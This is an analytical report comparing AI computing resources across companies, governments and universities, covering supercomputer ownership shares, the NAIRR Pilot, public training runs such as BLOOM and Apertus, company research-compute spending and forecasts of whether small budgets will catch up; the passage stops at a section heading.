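The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, is a poor guide to AI hardware. Entry is voluntary, and many companies don't enter because the test ties up a machine that could be earning money. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues therefore built their own dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

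Pilz and colleagues ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They used GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. They added systems from the Top500, company announcements and Epoch AI's model database. The final dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 onwards, plus some older ones. They calculated ownership shares from the 470 systems that remained after they removed planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful entries.

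The paper estimates that its dataset contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on a comparison with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many the largest companies owned. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It probably includes a much larger share of government machines, because governments publicise them.

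### Do the growth rates match the ownership shares?

From January 2019 to March 2025, the performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading government and university systems by a factor of 1.9. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% to 80%, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Joint public and private projects account for the rest.

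The shares and the growth rates are roughly consistent. The shares imply that private capacity went from 0.67 times public capacity to 5.3 times, an eightfold rise in the ratio. The growth rates imply that the ratio rose by a factor of 2.7/1.9, or 1.42, per year, which compounds to about 8.7 over the period.

However, this comparison mixes growth rates for the leading machines with shares of the total capacity of all machines. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, also reports that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year in the private sector and 1.8 a year in the public sector.

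| Basis | Rise in the private-to-public ratio, 2019–2025 | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported shares | 8 times | 5.3 |
| Growth of leading systems | 8.7 times | 5.8 |
| Growth of total capacity | 12 times | 8.1 |

The total-capacity rates fit the shares worst, although they should fit best. They predict a public share of about 11% instead of 15%. Rounding could explain most of this, since true rates of 2.65 and 1.85 would give a ninefold rise in the ratio of private to public capacity. The private share in 2019 was also slightly below 40%, which narrows the gap further. The figures are therefore consistent within their precision.

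Total private capacity grew no faster than the leading private machines. This is a little odd, because Pilz and colleagues write that companies also built many more supercomputers, which should have made the total grow faster. Incomplete coverage may have hidden the extra growth, since a company is likely to announce a record-breaking cluster but may never mention its ordinary ones.

### The public share is probably well below 15%

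The public share of 15% is better read as an upper limit, since the systems missing from the dataset mostly belong to companies. If the dataset included every public machine and 15% of the world's total capacity, the public share of that total would be about 2%.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, a newer list, gives GPU counts for large clusters up to October 2026. Its entries for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, add up to about 485,000 installed GPUs. Government and university systems have about 63,000 of these, or 13%, which is close to the 15% in the earlier dataset. However, the newer list also has incomplete coverage of private clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) points out that national machines are easy to count exactly, whereas private fleets are harder to observe and much larger.

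Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that imply Nvidia had made between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. The 63,000 public GPUs would be at most 2.5% of that, and less if one counts later production. The list omits many smaller university clusters, as well as public machines with AMD or Intel chips, so the public share of all AI computing power could be somewhat higher, though a few per cent seems more likely than 15%.

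Data on chip ownership are consistent with either figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All other companies and public institutions owned the remaining 29%.

Ownership also differs from access. Universities can rent company machines, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics. The "public" category includes machines that most academics can't use. The largest, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

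### The gap in 2026

In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest known company system. El Capitan's performance matched that of about 44,000 H100s. Researchers often use such H100-equivalents to compare machines with different chips.

Company sites have since grown faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. Meta's Prometheus held the record in May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and his team had extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend to 500,000 by June 2026.

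By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had installed 550,000 GPUs there by late September, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk. These are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and at Epoch AI's conversion rate they have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s. El Capitan has about 3% of that computing power.

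The drop from 22% to 3% in a year and a half doesn't establish a steady trend, because it depends on one machine in each sector and public machines arrive years apart. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory says it is still planning a system called Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If Solstice were running today, it would have about 18% of the power of Colossus 2, but company sites will have grown by the time it opens.

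Other governments are also planning machines. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the American think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Some of these will serve companies or government departments, and announced projects still need much work before they become working clusters.

### How fast have university clusters grown?

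Neither inventory separates universities from national laboratories very well. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, attempted this for high-performance computing (HPC), the field's term for supercomputers and large clusters. They looked at more than 50 leading research institutions and compared them with national laboratories and companies. They give these growth rates for 2020–2025:

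| Sector | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| University clusters | 17.8% | 2.3 times |
| National systems | About 43% | 6 times |
| Industrial systems | About 78% | 18 times |

The rates are hard to trust. The survey doesn't show how Shu and colleagues calculated them or which machines they used for each year, and the national figure of 43% a year conflicts with their own description. They write that the leading national systems doubled in speed about every 18 months, or 59% a year. They also describe a rise from 0.20 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) for Summit in 2020 to 1.74 for El Capitan in 2024, or 72% a year. The same rise over six years would be 43% a year, so they may have calculated the figure from 2018, when Summit started work.

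The speed comparison is also flawed, because it sets Summit's theoretical peak (0.20 exaFLOP/s) against El Capitan's measured speed on the Top500 test (1.74 exaFLOP/s). Comparing the two machines' peaks would give growth of 92% a year. For industry, a growth rate that mixed 8-bit and 64-bit figures would be almost meaningless, since the survey lists Nvidia's Eos at 18.4 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers but at 0.12 exaFLOP/s, about 150 times lower, on the 64-bit test.

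Universities have probably had the slowest growth of the three sectors. Shu and colleagues explain that campuses replace their machines only every three to five years and have limited money for equipment. This ranking also agrees with the better-documented gap between public and private systems. The 18% figure may be about right for ordinary campus clusters, many of which still rely heavily on conventional processors, but it is unsuitable for calculating how far universities have fallen behind in AI computing.

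### What a national programme delivers

The main US public programme for AI researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on existing government-funded machines, as well as services that companies donate. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

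In 2024, CSET added up the computing power of the pilot's initial machines and got 3.77 exaFLOP/s. That equals about 3,800 H100s at a peak of 989 TFLOP/s each. CSET's own estimate is 5,000 H100s, apparently because it assumed a slower version of the chip. Summit accounted for 87.5% of the total and was due to close in October 2024.

A machine's full speed overstates the compute available to projects that can use it for only part of the year. CSET multiplied each machine's speed by the hours allocated to AI projects and got a total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming perfect utilization. On the same basis, the 977,000 GPU-hours that one nonprofit used for the main pre-training phase of Olmo 3 would come to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the total for all those projects. CSET's total leaves out 750,000 of the 3.3 million allocated hours because they were not yet tied to a particular machine,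 but including them would not change the comparison much.

By September 2025, Summit had been removed from the list and newer machines had been added. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists 1,360 Hopper (H100-generation) GPUs at five computing centres. It also lists several hundred A100s and V100s, which would add about 340 H100-equivalents. Texas A&M University is buying 760 Hopper GPUs for $45 million, more than half as many as the pilot offers nationwide.

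If each project lasts a year, 900 teams in two and a half years works out to about 360 a year, and the 1,360 GPUs come to fewer than four per team. The real figure is probably lower because these machines also serve other users. The typical academic in the 2024 survey already had four GPUs, though these were mostly older models and often available for only days at a time. The pilot could therefore help a small group substantially while still leaving it far from the frontier.

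Individual shares vary a lot. Michael and Middelkoop reproduce, as a model of a good application, a request for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on Intel's Habana chips for 200 training runs. The GPU-hours equal nearly six GPUs running all year, or 5% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's main phase. A well-known scientist doesn't necessarily get more. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system for David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Even if each hour covers a whole node with four A100s, that is only 20,000 GPU-hours.

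A donation that is large by academic standards can be a small part of a company's capacity. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, Voltage Park promises a million H100-hours, about as many as Olmo 3's main phase took. Its fleet of 24,000 H100s could supply this in 42 hours. Donations are also less dependable than a public machine. The September 2025 list marks the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

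In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. The money won't pay for GPUs, because the NSF call, as listed in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, covers up to five years of operations, management and coordination and excludes the purchase of infrastructure. The center could still help by making existing machines easier to use. The award is about 7% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

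From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the official American category for those with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of national academic computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer present this as evidence that use remains concentrated. But the average R1 user got only about 1.2 times as much time as the average user elsewhere, so most of the concentration seems to come from who applies or gets accepted, not from how much time they get afterwards. These figures cover all fields of science and end before the NAIRR Pilot began, so the pattern in AI could be different.

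### JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI

Europe has put more of its public GPUs into a few large machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has 23,536 GPUs. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 10,752, and Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in the UK, has 5,448. All three use Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. In the United States, scientists can compete for time on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which has the computing power of about 14,600 H100s.

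The table shows how long Olmo 3's main pre-training phase would take on all the GPUs of each machine or programme if they ran as efficiently as Ai2's did.

| Machine or programme | H100-equivalents | Time for Olmo 3's main phase |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 1.4 million | 42 minutes |
| JUPITER | 23,500 | 1.7 days |
| Frontier | 14,600 | 2.8 days |
| Alps | 10,800 | 3.8 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 7.5 days |
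| Canada's national allocation, 2025 | About 1,600 | 25 days |
| NAIRR Pilot, H100-class GPUs only | 1,360 | 30 days |

The NAIRR row is hypothetical, because nobody can run one training job across five separate centres. The Canadian figure comes from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which offered 19,475 "reference GPU units" for 2025. An H100 counts as about 12 units. The Alliance received 702 applications, so an even split would give each project the equivalent of about two H100s, although many projects probably needed only conventional processors.

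Scientists also use these machines for climate models, particle physics and other work unrelated to language models. A typical project on JUPITER cannot claim 23,536 GPUs, just as a typical Canadian project cannot claim 1,600. A machine's size sets an upper limit on what one project could do, but whether any project gets near that limit depends on the people who allocate the time.

### The largest public and nonprofit runs

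A few groups have been allowed to use a large part of a public machine for one model. The most famous case is BLOOM, a 2022 language model from BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that the company Hugging Face organised. The French state gave BigScience time on its Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. The run used 384 A100s for nearly four months, which was almost all of the machine's 416 A100s. It took about 1.08 million GPU-hours, close to the budget in the title of the team's planning paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*

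Apertus, a Swiss model from September 2025, is larger. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on up to 4,096 GPUs, or 38% of those in the Alps supercomputer. The developers estimate that such a run takes about 90 days. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40B, a model for Spanish and other European languages, on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5.

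Ai2's Olmo 3 and Marin are also open models, but neither was trained on a state supercomputer. Stanford University researchers lead Marin and trained its largest 2025 model on TPUs that Google lends to academics for free.

The compute estimates below for all five models come from the 6*ND* shortcut. The last column compares each with the largest estimate for an industry model from the same year, which was 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's Minerva in 2022 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

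| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Share of the largest industry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/7 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1/80 |
| ALIA-40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1/220 |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1/400 |
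| Olmo 3 32B, main phase | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1/450 |

The Grok 4 estimate is the least certain figure here. If it were three times the true value, Apertus would have used about 1/26 of the compute of the largest industry run instead of 1/80, which is still a much smaller fraction than BLOOM's.

Epoch AI's September 2025 table lists Tsinghua University's GLM-130B as the academic-only model trained with the most compute. Apertus, which also comes from universities alone, used 18 times as much. Academic training runs have therefore grown more than the table indicates, though much less than company runs. The compute of the largest public run in this group grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from BLOOM to Apertus, while the industry record grew by a factor of more than five a year from Minerva to Grok 4.

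This gap between training runs has widened faster than the gap between machines. Each growth rate is based on only two models, so the difference could be partly chance. But companies' training runs have also become longer, and a company can devote most of a new cluster to one model, while the managers of a national supercomputer can rarely turn away researchers from every other field for months.

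BLOOM and Olmo 3 took about the same number of GPU-hours to train, but Olmo 3's run did nearly three times as much arithmetic because its chips were faster. A public programme that keeps its GPU-hours constant will likewise increase its training compute whenever it replaces its machines with faster ones.

None of these cases shows what an ordinary research group could do. BLOOM had a special grant of national computing time, and the Swiss and Spanish centres were partners in the models trained on their machines. Marin depends on Google's TPU Research Cloud, which Shu and colleagues describe as a shared cluster of more than 1,000 TPU devices, free to academics who agree to publish their results. Ai2 has unusual backing for a nonprofit. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models, though that is less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once.

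Public machines could support larger runs than these. At 40% utilization, the whole of JUPITER would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. A public model in 2026 would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 15 days on the whole machine, to reach the same fraction of the industry record as Apertus did in 2025. JUPITER would need more than three years to match the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra.

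## Company accounts: the compute that published training runs leave out

The training compute of a released model covers only the last step of its development. The developer first runs trials, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Databases of published models include almost none of this compute. At three companies whose spending is partly known, final training runs accounted for between about a tenth and a quarter of spending on research compute. Comparisons of finished models therefore greatly understate the compute available to company researchers. They may also understate the gap with universities, depending on how much compute academics use for their own trials.

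### What comes before the final run

A developer that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know beforehand that it will work, so it first tests new designs, data mixtures and training settings on small models. It then repeats the promising tests on larger models, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. If a developer tests 100 ideas at 1% of the final run's compute each, then retests the best ten at 10% each, the trials use twice as much compute as the final run.

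OpenAI has disclosed a little about how it divides its research chips. In August 2026, the month before it released GPT-6 Astra, it restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPUs allocated to these models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had only about a quarter of the GPUs in this work before the restriction. Their share may normally be higher, because OpenAI had already imposed other restrictions in July.

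### Final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of released models with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers. Final-run spending in the table is the final-run share multiplied by the total.

| Company | Research compute spending | Final runs | Share | Basis of the spending figure |
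|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | $480 million | 9.6% | Press reports of investor documents |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 – June 2025) | $27 million | 12.3% | Stock exchange filing |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 – September 2025) | $32 million | 22.6% | Stock exchange filing |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. It draws on reports by The Information and The New York Times about financial documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents put 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the last quarter projected. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. This assumption has little effect on the share, which would be 12% with no adjustment and 8% with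 three years.

The cost of the final runs is less certain, because most of it is the estimated cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total for final runs. The low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion.

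Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, since developers pay for a model's compute months before its release. They then used the hardware formula in reverse to convert each model's estimated FLOP into GPU-hours, and priced each GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.

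Pre-training utilization ranged from 15% to 35%, lower than Epoch AI usually assumes, because the H800 chips sold in China exchange data more slowly than H100s. With mid-range values, 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.6 million. GLM 4.5, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), would have cost about $11 million.

To measure the uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values. Each time they applied the same utilization and price to every model, so errors in these assumptions could not cancel out. For reinforcement learning, they give a utilization of 5–20% in the article but 1–10% in its appendix.

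MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. The central estimate is $18 million, more than half of the company's total for final runs in the table. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo.

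The periods these figures cover may also be wrong. In a separate breakdown based on the same filings, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a full year. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the half-year before. The two analyses may define research compute differently. But if MiniMax's $141 million covers nine months, a full year at that rate would lower its share to about 17%. Z.ai's true share is probably lower too, because its total leaves out research on its own hardware.

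These problems strengthen the main finding, that final runs are a minority of research compute spending, but they make it harder to compare companies. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, because a company behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and other companies' models. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three uncertain figures are not enough to show whether the prediction is right.

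If the prediction is right, universities would benefit, because a group that reproduces a known method can skip most of the exploration and needs little more compute than the final run uses. The group would still lack the compute to explore at that scale itself.

### What this does to the gap

If final runs take a tenth of a company's research compute, they understate its research resources tenfold. The same correction has to be made for universities before comparing the two:

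gap in research compute = gap in final runs × (academic share / company share)

Suppose the largest company run uses 1,000 times as much compute as the largest academic one, and 10% of the company's research compute goes to final runs.

| Academic share | Gap in research compute |
|---|---|
| 100% (no trial runs) | 10,000 times |
| 50% | 5,000 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Multiplying the gap by ten is therefore right only if academics do no trial runs. A university group with a one-off grant of supercomputer time may come close to that, since it doesn't have enough time for many trial runs. Most academic projects do many more. The sample application for the NAIRR Pilot requested time for 200 training runs, none of which has to be a "final" run. If they were all the same size, each would account for 0.5% of the training compute.

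Estimating the academic share would require the total compute of whole projects, including failed and unpublished runs. On the NeurIPS checklist, researchers are asked only whether a project took more compute than its paper reports, not how much more. The comparison with OpenAI should also cover the same period and kind of work. OpenAI's 9.6% covers a year of research on language, video and much else, whereas an academic paper usually describes one project.

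The company shares also measure dollars, not FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for about 18% of the operations. Counting only final runs would then understate the operations used in research by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10.

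### Research and serving customers

Companies also need compute to run finished models for customers. Counting all their chips as research equipment would exaggerate the gap, so the split matters:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
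| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures are the least certain. They come from The Information's report of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch AI calculated the serving cost from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, assuming that the remaining 60% of revenue all went to compute. Still, the two parts of the compute spending add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year.

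Research took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI's total compute had grown so much that research still used more than before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud spending that year at $16.3 billion, so research compute cost roughly $8 billion, up from $5 billion.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power five leading developers used for research and serving together at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it:

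| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The OpenAI estimate is one of the better ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales and the power each chip needs. A separate calculation from cloud spending and rental prices gives almost the same number, 1.6 million chips. The Anthropic estimate relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% as large.

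The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain for another reason. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which adverts and posts to show users, and that Google rents many to customers.

Half of OpenAI's total, taken as the share for research, is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 37 times the computing power of JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine. At 40% utilization, these chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. That is about 12 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run, so the ratio of about ten to one between research compute and final runs still looks plausible for 2026.

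Spending on compute has risen steeply since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. Its total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, compared with $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

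These totals include the cost of serving customers, and applying the 2025 split to them is risky. Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast, so serving may well take a larger share than before. Four times the spending also does not buy four times the compute when prices change. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

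### AI agents as a research input

Company researchers now also use compute through coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with some independence. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff.

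Coding-agent use at OpenAI has not grown smoothly. In October, Emberson estimated its recent growth rate from trend lines with breaks in them (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a chart on which the median stayed at $150–165 a day from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra around then.

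Agent use can't double every month for long. If 1,000 researchers each used an average of $2,000 of agent time a day, they would use $500 million in a working year, or 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Six more doublings would raise this to $32 billion.

Training-compute data exclude the compute that AI agents use to write code or check experiments, because it is inference. They also exclude any trial runs the agents start, unless those runs become part of a released model. Company accounts should include the cost somewhere, but outsiders can't tell whether it is listed under research or combined with the cost of serving customers.

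It is also hard to say how much research this compute produces. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less total time than the staff worked. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had more chips. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI does not expect research progress to rise as fast as these figures.

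For a university, agents are an extra expense. At $600 a day, one researcher's use over 250 working days would cost $150,000, more than the $130,000 price of a machine with four H100s in 2024. OpenAI pays only its own costs for the same work, which are roughly half what the university pays if OpenAI's margin on inference is about 50%, a figure Epoch AI considered plausible for 2024.

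## Forecasts and arguments: who will be able to run frontier experiments

Only a few companies can pre-train a frontier model today. University researchers can still run most other kinds of experiments. What they can learn about frontier models depends largely on how well results from cheap experiments carry over to the largest models, and on whether companies keep releasing models that outsiders can study.

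### What each kind of access allows

| Experiment | Questions it suits | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at frontier scale (10^26 FLOP or more) | Does a design or data mixture still help in the largest models? Which abilities appear only there? | A few companies |
| Pre-training a small model (up to about 10^22 FLOP) | How does one change in design, data or settings affect what a model learns? | University groups with four to eight good GPUs |
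| Fine-tuning or examining an open-weight model | How does a trained model work inside? How easily does more training change its behaviour? | Anyone with enough GPU memory for the model |
| Querying a closed model | How well do the newest products perform, and where do they fail? | Anyone who can pay for the tokens |

A developer would have to train a frontier model with and without a dataset to find out what the dataset contributes. Only a few companies could do this. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest compute estimates in December 2026 all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A university can run the same comparison on small models, since eight H100s can train one with several billion parameters in a month or two. However, the result may not hold for large models.

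Open-weight models let researchers look inside large models they could never have trained. Researchers usually can't find out why a model learned something, because few developers release the training data. Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 6,000 GB, the memory of 75 H100s. Even at 4 bits each, they would need 19 H100s, more than twice as many as a well-equipped group has.

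Querying a model is cheap by comparison. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. A test of 10,000 questions, each using 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost $220 with Kimi and $440 with Opus. However, the researcher sees only the answers and can't repeat the test once the company withdraws the model.

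### The case that small budgets will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that frontier developers' advantage will shrink even if their budgets keep growing exponentially. Their argument starts from a scaling law for language models:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and *C* is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Any loss above 1.7 is excess loss, which more compute can reduce.

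One paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. For both, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, and better methods get 2.8 times as much out of each operation. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 a year for the developer with the fixed budget, and 3.9 × 3.6 = 14 for the one with the growing budget.

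At the assumed price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, both start with 10^20 FLOP and an excess loss of 0.85. The formula then gives these values:

| Year | Large budget | Excess loss, $1,000 model | Excess loss, large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
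| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The excess loss falls by 34% a year for the large developer and 19% for the small one. At first the large developer pulls ahead. After a few years it has little excess loss left to remove, while the small developer is still improving, so the gap closes. It is widest after

*t* = ln[ln(*g*_h *g*_a *g*_i) / ln(*g*_h *g*_a)] / (0.155 × ln *g*_i) ≈ 3.3 years

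where *g*_h, *g*_a and *g*_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods and investment. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson date year 0 to 2017, when $1,000 could still pay for a leading model, which puts the widest gap around 2020.

This result depends little on the large budget, since the gap would hardly change if that budget stopped growing after five years. The exponent has a larger effect, and with the value of 0.057 from an earlier scaling law, the gap would take nine or ten years to peak.

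Convergence depends mainly on the improvements that both developers share. Without them, the $1,000 model's excess loss would stay at 0.85, and the gap would grow towards that figure. So the argument holds only if better methods reach small developers and work for them.

### Does a small gap in loss mean a small gap in ability?

Even a gap of 0.09 is large enough for an ideal judge to detect from a sentence or two of text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also calculate how much human text such a judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is widest and still only about 30 after ten years.

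They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by fitting an S-shaped curve. The scores converge too, but partly because of the test itself. No model in their data scored above 80%, and two models near a ceiling will get similar scores even if their other abilities differ.

Small differences in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and the second 8%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that large developers keep their advantage for longer when a task has more steps. This matters more now that people use models as agents.

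Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use have come close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro. This shows that good models are affordable to use, but not that developers with little money can train them. For training, they had only parameter counts as evidence, and the gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing.

The scaling law also describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are uncertain whether their conclusion holds when models learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, both of which developers now rely on heavily. In competitive settings, where a slight edge can decide who wins, the largest developer's lead might even keep growing.

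### Do better methods help small developers?

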